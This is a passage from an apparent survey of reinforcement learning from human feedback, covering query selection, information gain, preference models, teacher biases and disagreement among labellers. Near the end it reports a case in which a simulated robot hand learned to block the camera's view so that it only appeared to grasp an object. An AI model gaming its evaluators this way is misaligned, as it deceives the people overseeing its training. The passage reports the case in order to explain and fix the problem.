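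*Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Knox, Taylor and Stone, 2011) compared demonstrations with TAMER's approval and disapproval keys. Sixteen students used both to teach two simple tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and Mountain Car. Demonstrations produced better agents on both tasks, but the advantage almost disappeared in the results from each student's second method. Most students had started with the unfamiliar feedback keys, and feedback worked better after the researchers told later participants to give it more often. The researchers ran no significance tests on such a small sample.

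On Mountain Car, agents taught by demonstration consistently performed worse on their own than the students had while controlling them, and the students had no way to notice. Agents taught by feedback acted on what they had learned so far, so their performance during teaching was close to what they could do alone.

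## Choosing which clips to show and when

A teacher who judges clips sees only what the software picks, usually a tiny part of the agent's play, whereas people who demonstrate a task choose what to show the agent. Most of the possible pairs of clips would waste the teacher's time. For example, the table-clearing robot might carry two plates in one clip and sit stuck in a corner in the other. If the reward model already predicts a 99% chance that the teacher will prefer the plates, the answer provides on average at most 0.08 bits of information, compared with up to 1 bit when both answers are equally likely.

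If the software can't predict the teacher's answer to a question, the teacher may not know it either. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally plausible. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better would rule out half the range if the teacher answered correctly, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

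### Disagreement between reward models

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* introduced a simple selection method that several later systems copied. It uses disagreement among the three reward models the software already trains. For every pair of clips it will show, the software draws ten candidate pairs from the agent's rollouts. Each model predicts the probability that the teacher will prefer the first clip, and the software shows the pairs on which these predictions vary most.

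| First clip | Second clip | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries two plates | Stuck in a corner | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| Carries two plates | Carries two plates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Six plates on a tray | Two plates by hand | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.107 |

Here the software would ask about the tray, because few labels concern trays and the three models therefore extrapolate differently. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, also includes *entropy sampling*, which uses a single model and picks the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to 50/50. With model 2, entropy sampling couldn't distinguish the tray from the two nearly identical clips.

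Disagreement sampling has had mixed results. Using synthetic labels, Christiano and colleagues found that it performed worse than random choice on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that it was no better than random choice on Atari games and slowed updates to the reward model. By contrast, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement in all its experiments because it reliably gave better policies than the other selection methods. Its labels also came from programs, some of which were designed to make mistakes.

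### Why random choice is hard to beat

People's difficulty with close pairs can't explain the poor results in 2017, because the teacher in that comparison was a program that judged even the closest ones correctly. A better explanation is that the reward models may disagree most about behaviour that no longer matters. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that selection methods often pick clips unlike anything the current policy does. Suppose the table-clearing robot threw plates early in training but has since stopped. If few labels cover throwing, the models will disagree about which of two throws was worse, but the answer would hardly help the robot. The problem should be worst when the software picks from a store of all past rollouts.

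The paper's remedy is to focus on making the reward model accurate for the current policy's behaviour. This uses labels more efficiently, but rare behaviour can still matter, as the robot's six-plate trips did.

Choosing clips by disagreement might not have caught that fault either, because models that learn from the same labels can all be wrong in the same way. If all three models confidently predict that the teacher will prefer six plates, their predictions hardly vary, so the software is unlikely to show the teacher those clips. Random choice would at least show a six-plate trip occasionally. The variance of three predictions is also a noisy measure, and Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation.

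Random clips may also be informative enough, provided they show current behaviour. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reaches this conclusion for language models with up to seven billion parameters, using AI judges instead of people. The software picked the prompts with the least predictable responses, then the pairs of responses with the largest estimated difference in quality. This improved the win rate little or not at all compared with random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

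Selection made training more stable for one small model, Gemma-2B. With one of the judges, its average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.55 points when trained on random pairs, because some training runs collapsed, but barely changed when trained on selected pairs. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which differs from disagreement sampling. Choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty contributed to the much larger saving that Asghari and colleagues reported, so the rule probably matters.

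### Expected information gain

A good question is one that the software can't answer but the teacher can. *Expected information gain* measures this directly. Let *w* be one possible version of the teacher's reward, and let H be entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The gain from a question is

H(answer) − average over *w* of H(answer, given *w*)

The first term is the software's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how unsure the teacher would be, averaged over everything the teacher might want. Treating the three reward models above as three equally likely versions of *w* gives these values, in bits:

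| Question | Software's uncertainty | Teacher's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plates or stuck in a corner | 0.19 | 0.19 | under 0.01 |
| Two nearly identical clips | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tray or two plates by hand | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Disagreement sampling selects the same clips here, so it can work as a substitute for information gain that takes less computation. Information gain is the better formula, but switching to it wouldn't help much if three neural networks poorly represent what the teacher might want. Bıyık and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, which lets the software keep a large sample of plausible weights.

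They compared information gain with *volume removal*, an established rule for choosing questions whose answers should eliminate the most candidate rewards. They proved that volume removal gives its highest score to a question that shows the same clip twice. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the search usually settled on some other question before finding that one.

In the user studies, 15 people taught a simulated car and a simulated ball-tossing robot, and 12 taught a real Fetch robot. For each task, they answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. In the two simulations, participants also saw the resulting behaviour, and they preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions.

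These results show that information gain is better than a rule with a serious flaw. They are weaker evidence on whether it is better than random choice, which the user studies didn't include. In simulation, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did.

Bıyık and colleagues also let the teacher answer "about equal". Their formula includes a threshold, δ, for the smallest difference a person can notice:

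P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R₂ − R₁))

The teacher answers "about equal" with the remaining probability. With δ = 1 and two equally good clips, the teacher picks each clip 27% of the time and answers "about equal" 46% of the time. Simulated users consistently gave fewer wrong answers when they had this option.

The same calculation can tell the software when to stop asking questions, if each question is given a penalty. The software should stop once no remaining question is expected to provide more information than its penalty. The penalty might represent the time an answer takes, but somebody then has to decide how many bits of information a few seconds of a person's time are worth.

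Learning more about the reward also isn't always useful. If the robot would clear the table the same way whatever the teacher said about trays, asking about trays wastes a question. Christiano and colleagues say the software should ideally choose queries by the expected value of their information, but they left this to future work. OPRIDE's way of choosing its ten pairs is a step in this direction.

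### Making questions easier to answer

Software can also filter out confusing pairs of clips before it looks for informative ones. *CLARIFY* (2025) represents each clip as a list of numbers and measures the distance between the two clips in a pair. It uses the labels collected so far to estimate which distances usually go with clear answers rather than ambiguous ones. It then favours pairs at those distances and, among these, picks the ones with the most disagreement.

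*Asking Smarter Questions* adds a note to each question that names a feature of the task for which the robot's estimate is uncertain and asks the teacher to focus on it. The method starts from demonstrations, which often teach some features well and others badly. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to a person. The software keeps what it learned about the laptop and discards what it learned about the distance to people, so the questions with the highest information gain are mostly about that distance.

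Twelve people tested this on a simulated robot arm, answering ten questions for each task and condition. Discarding the misleading beliefs and adding the note each made the reward more accurate, and combining them worked better still. The note also made questions easier to answer and reduced the workload. However, the researchers told the software which feature the demonstrations had taught badly. In normal use, the software would have to work this out and could get it wrong.

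Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. In simulations with one badly taught feature, rewards learned with the note improved over the first few questions and then got worse. The answers showed the simulated teacher's preferences about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. Some participants had the same concern, and one wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature. The note is probably most useful for the first few questions.

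### Creating situations as well as behaviour

A robot working in a kitchen without a tray will never record a clip showing a tray, however well the software chooses among its rollouts. *CRED* (Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design; Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has the software design both the situation and the robot's behaviour in it.

The software samples rewards that fit the teacher's answers so far and keeps a few that differ greatly from one another. For each of these, it computes the path the robot would take if that reward were the true one. It then picks the pair of paths with the highest information gain. An outer search repeats the process in different simulated environments, for example with objects moved around a table or a road changed from grass to gravel, and keeps the environment that gives the best question.

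Suppose the software hasn't learned whether the teacher minds the robot carrying coffee over a phone. If the phone is in a corner, every sensible path avoids it, so comparing those paths can't show whether the teacher minds. Moving the phone to the middle of the table makes the teacher choose between a short path over it and a longer one around it.

Twenty-five people used CRED and two alternatives on a tabletop task and a delivery task, answering six questions per task with each method. One alternative showed random paths in randomly changed environments. The other kept the environment fixed and showed what the robot would do under its current best estimate of the reward, with some random variation. Accuracy was the correlation between the learned reward and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

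| Median result | CRED | Random paths | Current best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reward correlation, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Participants also reported the lowest mental workload with CRED. The differences in accuracy were statistically significant, except for the one between 0.97 and 0.75 on the tabletop task. The researchers told people what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, and set the true reward's weights themselves. The study therefore shows that CRED can recover an assigned preference from six answers, which may be easier than discovering what somebody wants. Participants judged paths drawn as arrows on a picture of the scene, which takes less effort than watching two videos.

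The delivery task shows why tests with simulated users can mislead. In those tests, random paths in random environments did at least as well as CRED, partly because they didn't have to reach the goal and so covered a wider variety of behaviour. CRED did better with people, who found aimless paths harder to interpret, whereas a program can compare them as easily as sensible ones.

CRED needs a simulator that can rearrange the environment, a known list of features and a lot of computation, since each candidate environment requires a new path search. Besides providing variety, the simulator can safely show bad behaviour. *Asking Smarter Questions* showed its clips in simulation for this reason. It noted that a real robot would need a safety filter, and that reward models fitted only to acceptable behaviour tend to overrate behaviour people would reject.

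### Asking when progress stalls

The schedules described earlier collect most labels near the start of training, whether or not the agent is struggling. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and J H (2025) propose SPARQ, a method that asks for help only when learning stalls. It sends a query if performance drops by more than a set amount or fails to improve for a set number of steps. It then waits before asking again, and stops when the query budget runs out.

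SPARQ was tested on one task, in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube. The teacher was a program that answered queries with a better action, so nobody judged any clips.

| When the agent asked | Final success | Share of query budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |

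SPARQ used about half as many queries as asking at every step. Asking at random reached the same success rate with slightly fewer queries than SPARQ, so the test gives no evidence that stalls are the best moments to ask. Muraleedharan and J H explain that the task was so simple that help was useful at almost any time. They also report that SPARQ learned more steadily and spread its queries more evenly, which could make it less tiring for a person. They leave repeated tests with different random seeds to later work.

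Applying the rule to clip feedback raises a bigger problem, because SPARQ needs a reliable measure of progress. In the cube task, the software could use the distance to the goal, but an agent that learns its reward from clips has only its predicted reward, which can rise while the behaviour gets worse. The robot that discovered it could carry six plates at a time would appear to be making excellent progress, so SPARQ wouldn't query the teacher when feedback was most needed. Some regular queries are therefore necessary even when training seems to be going well.

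The software in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) groups similar situations and asks more questions about the groups where recent feedback differed most from the robot's predictions. It asks at least one question about every group in each round, so it can still discover unexpected mistakes. It also chooses the form of feedback, such as approval or a correction, taking into account how much effort each form requires and how likely the person is to respond. In four simulated settings, this reduced harmful side effects at least as much as the alternatives did. The feedback was simulated or came from existing recordings, and the method assumes that any answer is immediate and correct.

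### Exploring to find good questions

Once the table-clearing robot has stopped using the tray, its new rollouts contain no clips of tray use for any method to select. *UBP2* (Uncertainty-Balanced Preference Planning; Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by planning the robot's exploration and choosing its questions together.

The robot learns a model of how its environment responds to its actions, and uses it to imagine possible sequences of actions. The software gives each sequence a score:

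score = predicted return + bonuses for uncertainty

The bonuses cover uncertainty about the reward, about what will happen, and about the long-run value of where the sequence ends. The robot takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence and then plans again. Suppose carrying two plates by hand has a predicted return of 2 and a total bonus of 0.1, using the tray has a return of 1.5 and a bonus of 1, and throwing the plates has a return of −3 and a bonus of 1. Adding these gives scores of 2.1, 2.5 and −2, so the robot tries the tray. If it used only the bonuses, throwing the plates would score as high as using the tray.

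The software then searches all recorded behaviour for pairs of clips with high predicted reward and high uncertainty about that reward. This keeps the queries on behaviour the robot might adopt, which should reduce the mismatch between queries and policy. Once the label budget runs out, the robot stops exploring this way and follows an ordinary learned policy.

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks with a synthetic teacher. Its success rate, averaged over the whole of training, was 76.1%, compared with 60.8% and 61.6% for two earlier methods. Because this average includes the early stages, it rewards learning quickly. The researchers also switched off parts of the method:

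| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the reward | 75.5% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about long-run value | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about what will happen | 69.8% |
| No special selection of pairs | 69.3% |
| None of the above | 62.6% |

Selecting pairs this way raised the average by nearly 7 points and beat disagreement and entropy sampling on the harder tasks. Exploring to learn how the environment works helped about as much. Exploring to reduce uncertainty about the reward added almost nothing, perhaps because the other bonuses already led the robot to try new things.

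A human teacher might benefit less from this selection rule than the synthetic teacher, which could always tell which of two clips was better. A person may struggle to choose between two clips with high predicted reward because both look good. The exploration would also need limits on a real robot, since some of the uncertain behaviour will cause damage.

### Information per minute

Most of these experiments count queries, but a teacher also spends time thinking about each answer and waiting for the next pair. Suppose a random pair provides 0.1 bits of information and takes 4 seconds to judge, a typical time in the 2017 experiments. That comes to 1.5 bits per minute. A carefully chosen pair might provide 0.3 bits, but if the teacher has to wait 45 seconds for it, as participants in the DemPref study did, the rate falls to about 0.4 bits per minute. To beat random choice, the software would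 have to find the pair in under 8 seconds, or under 4 seconds if the pair also took twice as long to judge.

On this measure, elaborate methods of choosing clips make most sense when the teacher will answer only a few questions and the reward depends on a few known features, as in CRED. When an agent needs thousands of labels to train a neural network, random clips of its recent behaviour are a strong default, and a more complicated method should have to beat them in tests with people.

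The software can avoid most of the waiting by preparing a batch of questions while the teacher is away or still answering the last batch. But it can't use the answer to one question to choose another in the same batch, and the ten pairs with the most disagreement may all show the same tray. *B-Pref* therefore includes methods that first find a large set of uncertain pairs and then choose a varied subset.

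## How people judge clips, and where their judgement misleads

However carefully the software picks a pair of clips, it still has to interpret the answer. The usual reward model relies on several assumptions about the teacher:

- The teacher adds up the reward inside each clip and prefers the larger total.
- The answer concerns what the agent did, not what it should do next.
- The same behaviour gets the same answer early and late in training.
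- The wording and the buttons don't affect the answer.
- All teachers want the same thing.
- The clip shows everything that matters.

The Bradley–Terry formula allows for random mistakes, and *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* also assumes that 10% of answers are pure guesses. These mistakes tend to cancel out over many labels. But a teacher who breaks one of the assumptions above errs in the same direction each time, so extra labels reinforce the reward model's error.

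### Summed reward or regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let R be the sum of the rewards in the clip, and let V be the most reward the agent could still collect from a given situation. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

Perfect behaviour has a regret of zero. The two models turn different quantities into a probability in the same way:

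Summed reward: P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

Regret: P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂))

Suppose the table-clearing robot has ten plates to load. It earns 1 point for each plate it loads, and loses 10 points for each plate it breaks and 1 point for each fork it drops. In the first clip, it loads a plate but nudges another off the table, and the clip ends with that plate in mid-air. In the second, a plate is slipping from its gripper, and it saves the plate the only way it can, by knocking a fork to the floor.

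| | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|
| V(start) | 10 | 9 |
| Summed reward, R | 1 | −1 |
| V(end) | −2 | 10 |
| Regret | 11 | 0 |

The chance that the teacher prefers the first clip is 88% under the summed-reward model and about 1 in 60,000 under the regret model. Knox and colleagues use a similar example, in which one car speeds towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet and another escapes a crash with a scrape.

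When luck plays a part, Knox and colleagues calculate regret from the average result of each action instead of the actual result. A robot that balances a glass on the edge of the table then has high regret even if the glass happens to stay there. This also resolves the earlier gamble example, because a teacher who judges by regret correctly prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where the agent loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited supply of preferences based on regret always identifies the best policies.

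To find out how people judge clips, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10 × 10 grid, earning 50 dollars at its destination and losing 50 if it hits a sheep. They practised driving the van and then compared pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

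Where a clip began and ended influenced the answers, even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward. On preferences held back for testing, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to giving the participants' actual answers a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50% respectively. The regret model describes people better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

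With about 90 preferences or fewer, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model, while both always did so with about 180 or more. The regret model had this advantage even though the researchers had picked some of the pairs to help the summed-reward model, which otherwise produced policies worse than moving at random.

The drawback is that V depends on the reward, so each change to the reward model requires working out the best behaviour again. Knox and colleagues approximated V using a set of policies prepared in advance, which is manageable for a van on a grid. They left neural-network rewards to later work.

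Fitting the simpler model to regret-based answers can still produce an agent that behaves well, provided that episodes have a fixed length. A clip's regret is a sum over its steps, so the software would learn the negative regret of each step and treat it as a reward. The best action would score 0 and every other action less, and the agent would maximise the total. Such a reward also gives the agent immediate feedback on whether an action was a mistake, which may partly explain why human labels sometimes guided agents better than the true reward did.

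Labels based on regret also stay valid as the agent improves, because regret compares behaviour with the best possible behaviour rather than with what the agent usually does. But the teacher has to know what that best behaviour is. Someone who has never seen the robot use a tray may find no fault with it carrying plates by hand.

### Teaching the teacher

Another approach is to change how people answer so that their answers fit the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Showing participants each clip's calculated regret or summed reward made their answers closely follow the model based on that number. This shows that people can follow either model, but the method isn't practical because calculating the numbers requires the reward that the teacher is supposed to supply.

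Training people to apply a rule also worked well, but when participants had to learn a rule and then apply it to a new task, the training failed for one of the models, perhaps because the session was too tiring. Rewording the question takes much less effort than training. It moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only for some combinations of model and setting.

Displaying the true return can also contaminate a test with human volunteers. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed it above each clip so that its five volunteers could consult it when they couldn't decide. In pairs like the one the paper illustrates, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect, so they evidently weren't just following the number. When they found a pair hard to judge, though, their labels may partly reflect the hidden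 reward function.

### Rewards meant as advice

People may also use feedback to say what should happen next. In an early study, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. While Sophie acted, they could drag the mouse to send any reward from −1 to 1, and they could click on an object to show what the reward was about. The instructions described these messages as feedback and explained that people couldn't tell Sophie what to do.

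Fifteen of the 18 nevertheless rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. They were presumably trying to get Sophie to pick it up, since there was no progress to praise. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had just used. The learning algorithm ignored which object people chose and credited whatever had just happened. All but one of the participants still taught the task successfully.

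Judging a recording removes most of the temptation to steer the agent, because it has already acted. But a teacher might still choose a clip as encouragement. Suppose the table-clearing robot reaches towards the tray in the worse of two clips, and the teacher picks that clip to encourage it to use the tray. The label stays in the training data even after the robot has learned to use the tray, and the reward model may go on rewarding the reach itself. Giving the teacher a separate way to offer advice, such as a remark or a correction, would keep advice out of the labels.

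Sophie's teachers also favoured praise. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most people gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing well. Some said they expected the robot to learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suspect that people gave up on negative rewards because Sophie didn't visibly react to them, and they planned to let the robot respond by undoing an action. If an agent adds up ratings as rewards, a bias towards praise can encourage it to go round in circles. The bias doesn't affect comparisons between two clips, because preferring one means rejecting the other.

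People gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected feedback to decline. Participants explained that they had come to see their feedback was helping. This pattern fits poorly with the usual labelling schedules, which collect most labels near the start, when the teacher understands the agent least and has seen the least progress.

### Praise that depends on the agent's skill

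MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge the same action differently as an agent improves. Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour. In its first two runs, it either crossed the green squares ("bad"), took a needlessly long route around them ("alright") or took the shortest permitted route ("good"). In the third run, every dog took the long route. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50, labelled as a mild electric shock, to 50.

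| Dog's first two runs | Average rating of the first step in the third run |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People rewarded the same step when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't. They had also read a description of the dog's ability beforehand, which probably strengthened the effect.

MacGlashan and colleagues think that such feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the agent usually does:

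A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Here Q is the return from taking action *a* and then following the agent's current policy, and V is the return the agent can expect from that policy. Suppose dragging a plate is worth 1, carrying it by hand is worth 2 and using a tray is worth 3. If the choice affects nothing that happens later, the feedback for carrying a plate by hand depends on the robot's habits, whereas its regret doesn't:

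| What the robot usually does | Advantage of carrying by hand | Regret of carrying by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Drags the plate | +1 | 1 |
| Carries it by hand | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the tray | −1 | 1 |

This is sensible teaching, because the teacher can praise each improvement, stop once it has become a habit, and then ask for more. But it causes a problem for a reward model trained on every rating collected so far. Praise from the first week and criticism from the third would average out to a neutral rating for carrying plates by hand, although both were right when the teacher gave them. Dropping old labels, as in the 2017 Atari experiments, limits the problem. Comparisons should also help, because the teacher judges each clip against the other, but the experiment with the dog didn't test them.

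MacGlashan and colleagues instead built COACH, an algorithm designed for this kind of feedback. It has no reward model. It treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the policy directly, so the policy doesn't change when the trainer gives no feedback. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several skills.

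Praise sometimes caused TAMER to unlearn a behaviour. The trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rapid rewards, and later gave it a single reward when it did so again. Because this reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, TAMER lowered its estimate, and the robot drove off. Any model that predicts ratings could make this mistake when a teacher's enthusiasm fades.

The demonstration involved one expert trainer who knew how the algorithm worked, so it is weak evidence about ordinary users. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH could behave sub-optimally under three types of feedback, including feedback based on advantage. They proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges for all three.

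### A thumbs-up or a score out of ten

People's standards can change even if the agent's behaviour doesn't. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each clip good or bad, and half scored it from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips were the same as the first 100, but nobody told the workers.

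| Kind of answer | Share of clips that got a matching answer the second time |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| Score, exact match | 25.2% |
| Score, within 1 point | 58.2% |
| Score, within 2 points | 77.7% |

Scores picked at random would match to within two points only about 40% of the time, while random answers of "good" or "bad" would match half the time. Scores are therefore more reliable than the rate of exact matches suggests. More strikingly, people contradicted themselves within half an hour on about a quarter of the simplest possible judgements, even though the task was easy.

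The average answer shifted noticeably between the two sessions for 74 of the 90 workers, and for 48 of them it went up. If an agent had been training in between, the higher ratings would have looked like progress. A designer can check for this by occasionally showing a teacher an old clip again.

To make better use of the scores, Yu and colleagues then built STEADY, software that sorts each person's scores into a positive and a negative group as they arrive and gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to one group. A 6 can then count as criticism from someone who usually gives 9s. The researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's answers and ran each one ten times on the real robot. The best possible return was 14, and STEADY's agents averaged 4.22 points more than agents trained on good-or-bad answers and 5.12 more than agents trained on the raw scores.

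The raw scores did no better than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings until the software adjusted for how each person used the scale. All the workers judged the same recordings of a partly trained robot, so the experiment didn't test whether STEADY still works when both the agent and the teacher's standards are changing.

### Six ways to ask

A larger study compared six interfaces, although people used them to judge text and images instead of behaviour. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, report on 360 participants who helped software to summarise news articles or adjust the colours of photographs. The researchers wrote the paper in 2022. Each participant used one interface on one kind of task:

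- rating a single option
- choosing between two options, with ties allowed
- rating several options
- ranking several options without ties
- ranking several options with ties
- ranking several options with ties and with gaps to show how much better one is than another

The software proposed new options after each answer. People who rated one option at a time needed more rounds than people who chose between two or rated several. Longer lists took more time per round, but ranking several options with ties took about as long per option as choosing between two. In the summary task, people who couldn't mark ties said "I don't know" more often. This supports giving the teacher separate buttons for "equal" and "can't tell", because people without an "equal" button may press "can't tell" when they mean "equal".

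Ou and colleagues recommend the last interface, which combines ranking with gaps, but the evidence for it is mixed. With photographs, it led to better results than each of the others, judged by people's ratings or by the software's estimate of what they wanted. With summaries, it did no better than the other two ranking interfaces, and choosing between two options scored higher on the software's estimate. Participants' satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the interfaces that showed more than one option. The software's algorithm also varied between interfaces, which could explain some of the differences.

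The advantage of lists may not apply to clips, because a person can glance back and forth between four photographs but has to watch four videos one after another and remember them. For clips too, a wider choice of answers helps only if the learning software uses the extra answers. The software in this study discarded ties, even where the interface allowed them.

### When teachers disagree

When several people share the labelling, the reward model is usually trained as if all the labels came from one person. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the average person's pattern of good-or-bad answers differed significantly from those of 58% of the other people in the group, and their pattern of scores differed significantly from those of 84%. Part of the difference comes from how people use the scale, but some of it may reflect different ideas of what the robot should do.

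Methods that work well with a single teacher can fail when people disagree. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) introduces a method for choosing informative queries and tests it mainly with a synthetic teacher. The paper also uses crowd-sourced human labels, and suggests that conflicting preferences within the crowd may be hard for its algorithms to capture.

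One response is to learn how far to trust each teacher. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a number α for each teacher to the usual formula:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R₁ − R₂)))

Suppose the first clip's predicted return is 1 higher than the second's. A teacher with α = 1 prefers the first clip 73% of the time, a teacher with α = 0 answers at random, and a teacher with α = −1 prefers it only 27% of the time. The software learns each teacher's α together with the reward, so it can ignore a careless teacher and reverse the answers of one who is usually wrong. The teachers don't need to judge the same clips.

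However, the labels alone aren't enough to tell who is wrong. Reversing the reward and the sign of every α gives the same probabilities, so the method has to assume that most teachers are reliable. When most were reliable, it found the right direction in about 99% of tests with synthetic teachers, and its agents outperformed three alternatives on four simulated robot tasks.

People may also disagree because they want different things. If two members of a household want the table cleared quickly and a third wants it done quietly, the third may look like a teacher who is always wrong. Reversing the third person's answers would teach the robot to be noisy.

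*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals with differences in taste by sorting people into groups. Each user marks some clips as good or bad. The software starts with a few reward models, assigns each user to the one that best explains their labels, refits each model mainly to its own group's labels, and repeats. Labels from other groups keep a small weight so that a small group's reward model isn't fitted to only a handful of answers. The person deploying the robots chooses the number of groups, which also limits how many policies need safety testing.

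In four simulated walking tasks, the researchers created 30 users who cared to different degrees about qualities such as stability and saving energy. Each user gave only 50 or 100 labels. Dividing the users into three or five groups left them better off on average than using one shared policy or a separate reward for each user, and the least satisfied 30% were also better off. Separate rewards could work better if each user gave many more labels. However, the users were programs with fixed tastes, whereas real people also change their minds.

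Asking each person some questions twice helps to tell these cases apart. If people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, the labels are probably just noisy. If each person is consistent but they disagree with each other, averaging their answers may produce a robot that suits nobody.

### What a clip leaves out

A camera pointed at the table shows a clean surface whether the robot has put the cutlery away or swept it onto the floor. A teacher who sees only the surface will prefer the faster method, which may be the sweep. If the teacher notices that something is missing and answers "can't tell", the software discards the pair of clips, so the fault still isn't penalised. A wider shot solves this problem but makes small faults, such as a chipped plate, harder to see.

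The end of the clip cuts off consequences in the same way. The delivery results suggest that people partly make up for this by judging the situation in which a clip ends, but those participants had learned the rules and driven the van themselves. Someone who doesn't know that a wet glass slips easily may see nothing wrong in a clip that ends just before it falls. Showing the teacher what happened next supplies the missing information and can help keep marks on single moments from being short-sighted.

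When a clip shows the outcome, people may judge the robot's luck rather than its decision. If a glass left on the edge of a table doesn't fall before the clip ends, the teacher may conclude that it was safe there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat judging by decisions and judging by outcomes as separate models of preference. A designer who extends clips to show outcomes should also tell teachers which way to judge.

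### Behaviour that only looks right

In OpenAI's 2017 account of its work on human preferences, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The agent could learn this without intending to deceive anyone, because it only had to reach such a position once by chance in a clip that the teacher preferred. The reward model then scored the position highly, and training made it more common.

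Collecting more feedback doesn't fix this, because the teacher will approve the false grasp again when it appears in new clips. It can fix the problem when an agent is exploiting the errors of a fixed reward model. Adding teachers doesn't help either if they all watch from the same angle, because they will all make the same mistake.

The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. OpenAI says this addressed the problem, but gives no figures for how often people were fooled before and after. The lines also deal with only one kind of illusion. A second camera would make it harder for a wrong position to look right in both views. The most direct test is to have the hand lift the object, which won't move if the hand hasn't grasped it.

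## How much human time the teaching takes

More labels help average out random mistakes, but each one takes a person's time. Researchers usually report how many labels a method needs, which is easy to count but can be a poor guide to the hours a person spends teaching.

### Five measures of efficiency

| Measure | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Answers from the teacher | How long each answer takes |
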